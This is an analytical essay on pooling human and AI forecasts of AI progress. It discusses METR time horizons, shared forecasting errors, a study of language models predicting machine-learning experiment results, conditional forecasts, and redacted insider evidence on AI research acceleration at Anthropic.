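In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Bazir reports that the experts put the probability at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. By November 2026 AI had solved one, which Alexander cites as an example of progress that came faster than forecasters expected. If the experts' 20% was spread evenly over the years to 2030, they gave about a 5% chance of this happening so soon. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters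 also gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but any weighted average of those forecasts would also have been 5%.

A second question was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was almost as long as the experts' median forecast for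 the end of the year.

LEAP also asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer in February 2026 was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably reached parity. Parity doesn't settle a question about beating the score, but the later dates already look too cautious.

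Superforecasters were part of what this question measured, and they gave the earliest date, but not all of them thought the event would mean much. Good Judgment quotes one who said that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass by chance. If twenty entries each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

### The same trend line

A published trend explains the time-horizon forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a time horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to 3.4 hours by the end of December. The experts' median forecast was also 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. However the panelists reached their forecasts, the two medians contained almost no information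 beyond that trend, which a language model could have extrapolated in a second.

People with the same evidence can also disagree about the trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses METR's data to argue that progress is levelling off or possibly linear. If the horizon went from 0.75 to 1.5 hours in the seven months before the survey, a straight line gives 2.4 hours at the end of the year, compared with 3.4 for continued doubling. An average of the two forecasts is a compromise between two curves based on the same measurements.

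People and models can't easily forecast AI progress without being influenced by each other's judgements. Many published AI forecasts are in a model's training data, so blocking search removes only what people published after that data ends. Experts can also be influenced by models before they answer a survey. For example, they may have read Sarma and colleagues' report, for which language models did the primary drafting while people directed, checked and revised the work.

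To see what averaging can do about a common error, let s be the error that the human and the machine share, h the rest of the human's error and m the rest of the machine's. With a weight of w on the human, the error of the pool is

w(s + h) + (1 − w)(s + m) = s + wh + (1 − w)m

The weights change how much of h and m remains in the combined forecast, but all of s remains. Suppose both forecasts are 20 points too low for a shared reason, and each also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected squared distance from the right probability is 0.05 for one forecast, 0.045 for the average of two and 0.041 for the average of ten. Adding more forecasters with the same shared error can't bring it below 0.04. Comparing the forecasts won't reveal this error, because s cancels out of their difference, m − h, so a large panel can agree closely and still be 20 points too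 low.

One could estimate s from past outcomes and subtract it, but s may have changed since. Among LEAP participants who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 in nine months and experts by 0.20. A correction fitted to forecasts from 2022 would not account for the fact that people have already partly adjusted their forecasts.

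### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Few studies have scored language models on questions about AI. One exception, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), used questions that resolve quickly. Models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs on eight tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the score each change would produce.

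The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of 82% of the changes. All five models underestimated large effects, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models systematically underestimate the size of changes. But the published figures are evidence against a shared bias that a team could remove by stretching the predictions.

| Model | Share of variance explained (R²) | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
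|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The third column comes from the paper, and the last column is R² divided by the third. Anyone with incomplete information will underestimate the changes that turn out to be largest, because those include effects that nobody could foresee. Users need to know how large the actual change usually is when the model predicts a given change. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 unit, the actual improvement averaged 0.80. Its predictions were too large for the information it had, and making them larger would have made them worse.

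The same problem affects the record on AI progress. A list of breakthroughs that happened will make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look too cautious, unless it also includes breakthroughs that forecasters expected but that never happened. The tournament's questions date from 2022, so they are less open to this objection than Benjamin Todd's list of failed forecasts, which Alexander cites.

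Skill on one machine-learning task was a poor guide to skill on another. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Bansal and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Wang and others (a separate paper from the review of forecast combinations) in which records of past experiments improved models' predictions. Companies keep most such records private, so a researcher who has seen them may have information that a public model lacks.

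### Too few outcomes to learn weights

The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved after about three years. In an earlier example, detecting a typical gain from pooling took roughly 250 unrelated questions. Resolving that many at the tournament's rate would take 20 years, and the 38 questions cover several subjects besides AI. The next batch resolves in 2030, and developers will have replaced today's models many times by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the same difficulty for extreme risks, where feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for the outcome are hard to find.

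Short-run accuracy doesn't yet help in choosing between long-run forecasts. In the tournament, it had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about long-run risks, so giving more weight to accurate forecasters would favour neither the worried nor the unworried. The tournament's results can't start to show before 2030 whether accurate short-run forecasters are also more accurate at five or eight years. No study seems to have measured how quickly forecasts of AI progress lose accuracy as the horizon lengthens.

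In LEAP, experts followed the trend to the end of 2026 but gave 2030 as the median year for an 80% time horizon of 8 hours. The time horizon would reach 8 hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may just have become more cautious about distant dates. A hybrid system should collect experts' reasons for departing from the trend, because a machine can't reproduce those departures by extrapolating.

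Over longer periods, the wording of the question can matter more than the choice of forecaster. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Pooling a person's answer to one question with a machine's answer to the other would be meaningless. Pooling an old human forecast with a new machine forecast has similar problems, because the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous survey.

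Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one method would give. But the methods may not be very independent. Survey respondents and traders both read about new AI systems, and some will have read the computing models too, so the agreement may partly reflect the same news.

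### What would happen if

Many useful questions about AI are conditional, such as whether a capability would still arrive by 2028 if governments slowed its development. AI systems have done worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander consulted expect only gradual improvement. Conditional questions also produce fewer outcomes to learn from, because nobody can score a forecast whose condition isn't met.

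Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone deciding what to do. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and governments impose a slowdown in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones.

| | Chance the capability arrives without a slowdown | Chance with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 50% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 10% |
| Not knowing which | 38% | 44% |

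The slowdown makes the capability less likely in both worlds, but the right conditional forecast is higher with a slowdown because a slowdown is a sign that progress was fast. A policymaker wants to know the effect of the slowdown, which means comparing forecasts within each row. Alexander suggests that AI systems could make these comparisons by forecasting many combinations of conditions, which would take people far too long. Researchers at the institute plan to test the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

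A forecast's conditions can also be easy to miss when pooling. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance without such a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 20% likely. The unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, which is the number to pool with a machine's unconditional forecast. Lifland and colleagues also urge the industry to pause. If people act on the forecast, the event may not happen, even if the forecast was sound.

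### Results that outsiders can't see

Unpublished evidence from inside AI companies is the most promising source of independent information. Sarma and colleagues write that these companies own the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, such as internal productivity measures.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

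The published part of the case relies on a combined benchmark score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. These scores are independent information because they change the forecast and no public trend line includes them.

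But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can't check that evidence, so they have to judge METR's reliability instead.

Lifland and colleagues show how much can depend on that judgement. They calculate that METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. If the probability starts at 4% and METR would reach this conclusion 80% of the time when it was true, the new probability depends on the false-alarm rate, which is how often METR would reach the same conclusion when it was false. A false-alarm rate of 10% raises the probability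 to 25%, while a rate of 2% raises it to 63%. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason they moved their dates.

Other readers learned less from the same report. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid acceleration and so made only minor changes, and notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Without a dated forecast from before the report, nobody can check how much Mowshowitz already knew. METR's conclusion is now public and therefore shared information, so if Lifland, Mowshowitz and a language model with search all raise their forecasts because of it, a pool should count it once. The redacted evidence is still independent, but only METR and Anthropic have it.

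Insiders' numbers also need discounting. Sarma and colleagues warn that laboratory researchers have incentives to emphasize AI's growing contribution, while companies may be reluctant to share such figures because they fear regulation or reputational damage. These incentives work in opposite directions, so no fixed correction will remove their effect. Insiders can also make honest mistakes. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and framing.

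Insiders may leave some of what they know out of their published statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. A model given only the public version would have missed how close the estimate was to 2. METR drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

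Evaluators also have interests of their own. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic but disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing redactions could affect METR's future access. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favoured their own experimental ideas. This finding is reassuring but narrow, because nobody in the study asked a model about its own developer's prospects.

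### One question, step by step

Suppose a team wants to forecast this question: will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any AI model by 31 December 2027? From the 3.1 hours of May 2026, seven-month doubling gives 22 hours by that date. Doubling twice as fast gives about 157. The answer therefore depends on whether progress has sped up, which is where unpublished evidence could help. (A real team would start from METR's latest figure.)

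| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixes the source, the date and what happens if METR publishes nothing | Evidence that wording changes answers; the exact terms are a judgement |
| Blind human forecasts | Each person files a probability, reasons and any stake in the outcome | Experiments on order, mostly on tasks other than forecasting |
| Machine forecasts | Models from different companies forecast without published forecasts, then with them | Tiwari and colleagues' finding that showing models an existing forecast halved what they added |
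| Exchange | Everyone reads the reasons and marks what they had already counted | Mostly judgement; the small study of models exchanging reasons was inconclusive |
| Revision | The team stores new forecasts beside the old ones | Arithmetic, since a revised forecast alone doesn't reveal the first one |
| Pool | The team combines forecasts with cautious weights and no extremizing | Judgement about the weights, for lack of outcomes |

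The terms of the question matter because a benchmark may run out of tasks long enough to measure a 40-hour time horizon. Suppose two forecasters both think AI has a 60% chance of reaching that capability. One reports 60%, while the other multiplies it by a 75% chance that METR can measure and publish the result, and reports 45%. The team decides that the question resolves "no" if METR doesn't publish a measurement, and that the forecast is unconditional, so everyone must allow for a possible slowdown.

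Three people then forecast blind. A generalist says 30%, a machine-learning researcher 34%, and an evaluator who has seen unpublished results at a laboratory 65%. The evaluator can't reveal those results and would need permission even to give a probability, since it can reveal information about them. Two models working without published forecasts produce estimates of 28% and 36%. When given an expert panel's forecast of 20%, they produce 24% and 28%. Their average has moved from 32% to 26%, halfway to the panel's forecast, so the team pools the models' earlier forecasts.

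A simple average of the five forecasts is 39%, but it counts the public trend four times and the evaluator's evidence once, because their reasons show that the generalist, the researcher and both models all extended that trend. The team instead treats those four as a single forecast of 32%, their average, and has to decide how much weight to give the evaluator. If the team thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the unpublished evidence justifies 65%, and that otherwise 32% is right, the correct pool is 1/3 × 65 + 2/3 × 32 = 43%. The team should record the one-in-three figure as a judgement about the evaluator's reliability and interests.

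In the exchange, the researcher explains why METR may struggle to measure such long tasks. The evaluator hadn't considered this and drops to 55%. The generalist hadn't read METR's public report and rises to 40%. The researcher and the two models, given the same list of evidence, move to 38%, 38% and 40%. The four forecasts other than the evaluator's now average 39%, and the same weights give a pool of 44%. The pool has barely changed, but the gap between the evaluator and the others has halved because everyone now has the evidence that could be shared. The remaining gap comes mainly from evidence the evaluator can't show. The team must choose in advance which pool is official. The revised one seems the better choice here, since the evaluator's blind forecast didn't account for the measurement problem.

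The team can add a question that resolves before 2028 to learn about the weights sooner, such as whether the horizon will reach 24 hours by 30 June 2027. The old trend gives about 12 hours by then and the doubled pace about 47. Suppose the evaluator gives this a 70% chance and the other four average 30%. If it happens, the evaluator's weight should rise from 33% to 54%, and if it doesn't, it should fall to 18%. Such large changes from one question are justified only if the two views are the only candidates. A more cautious team would adjust the weights by less and add several such questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same benchmark.
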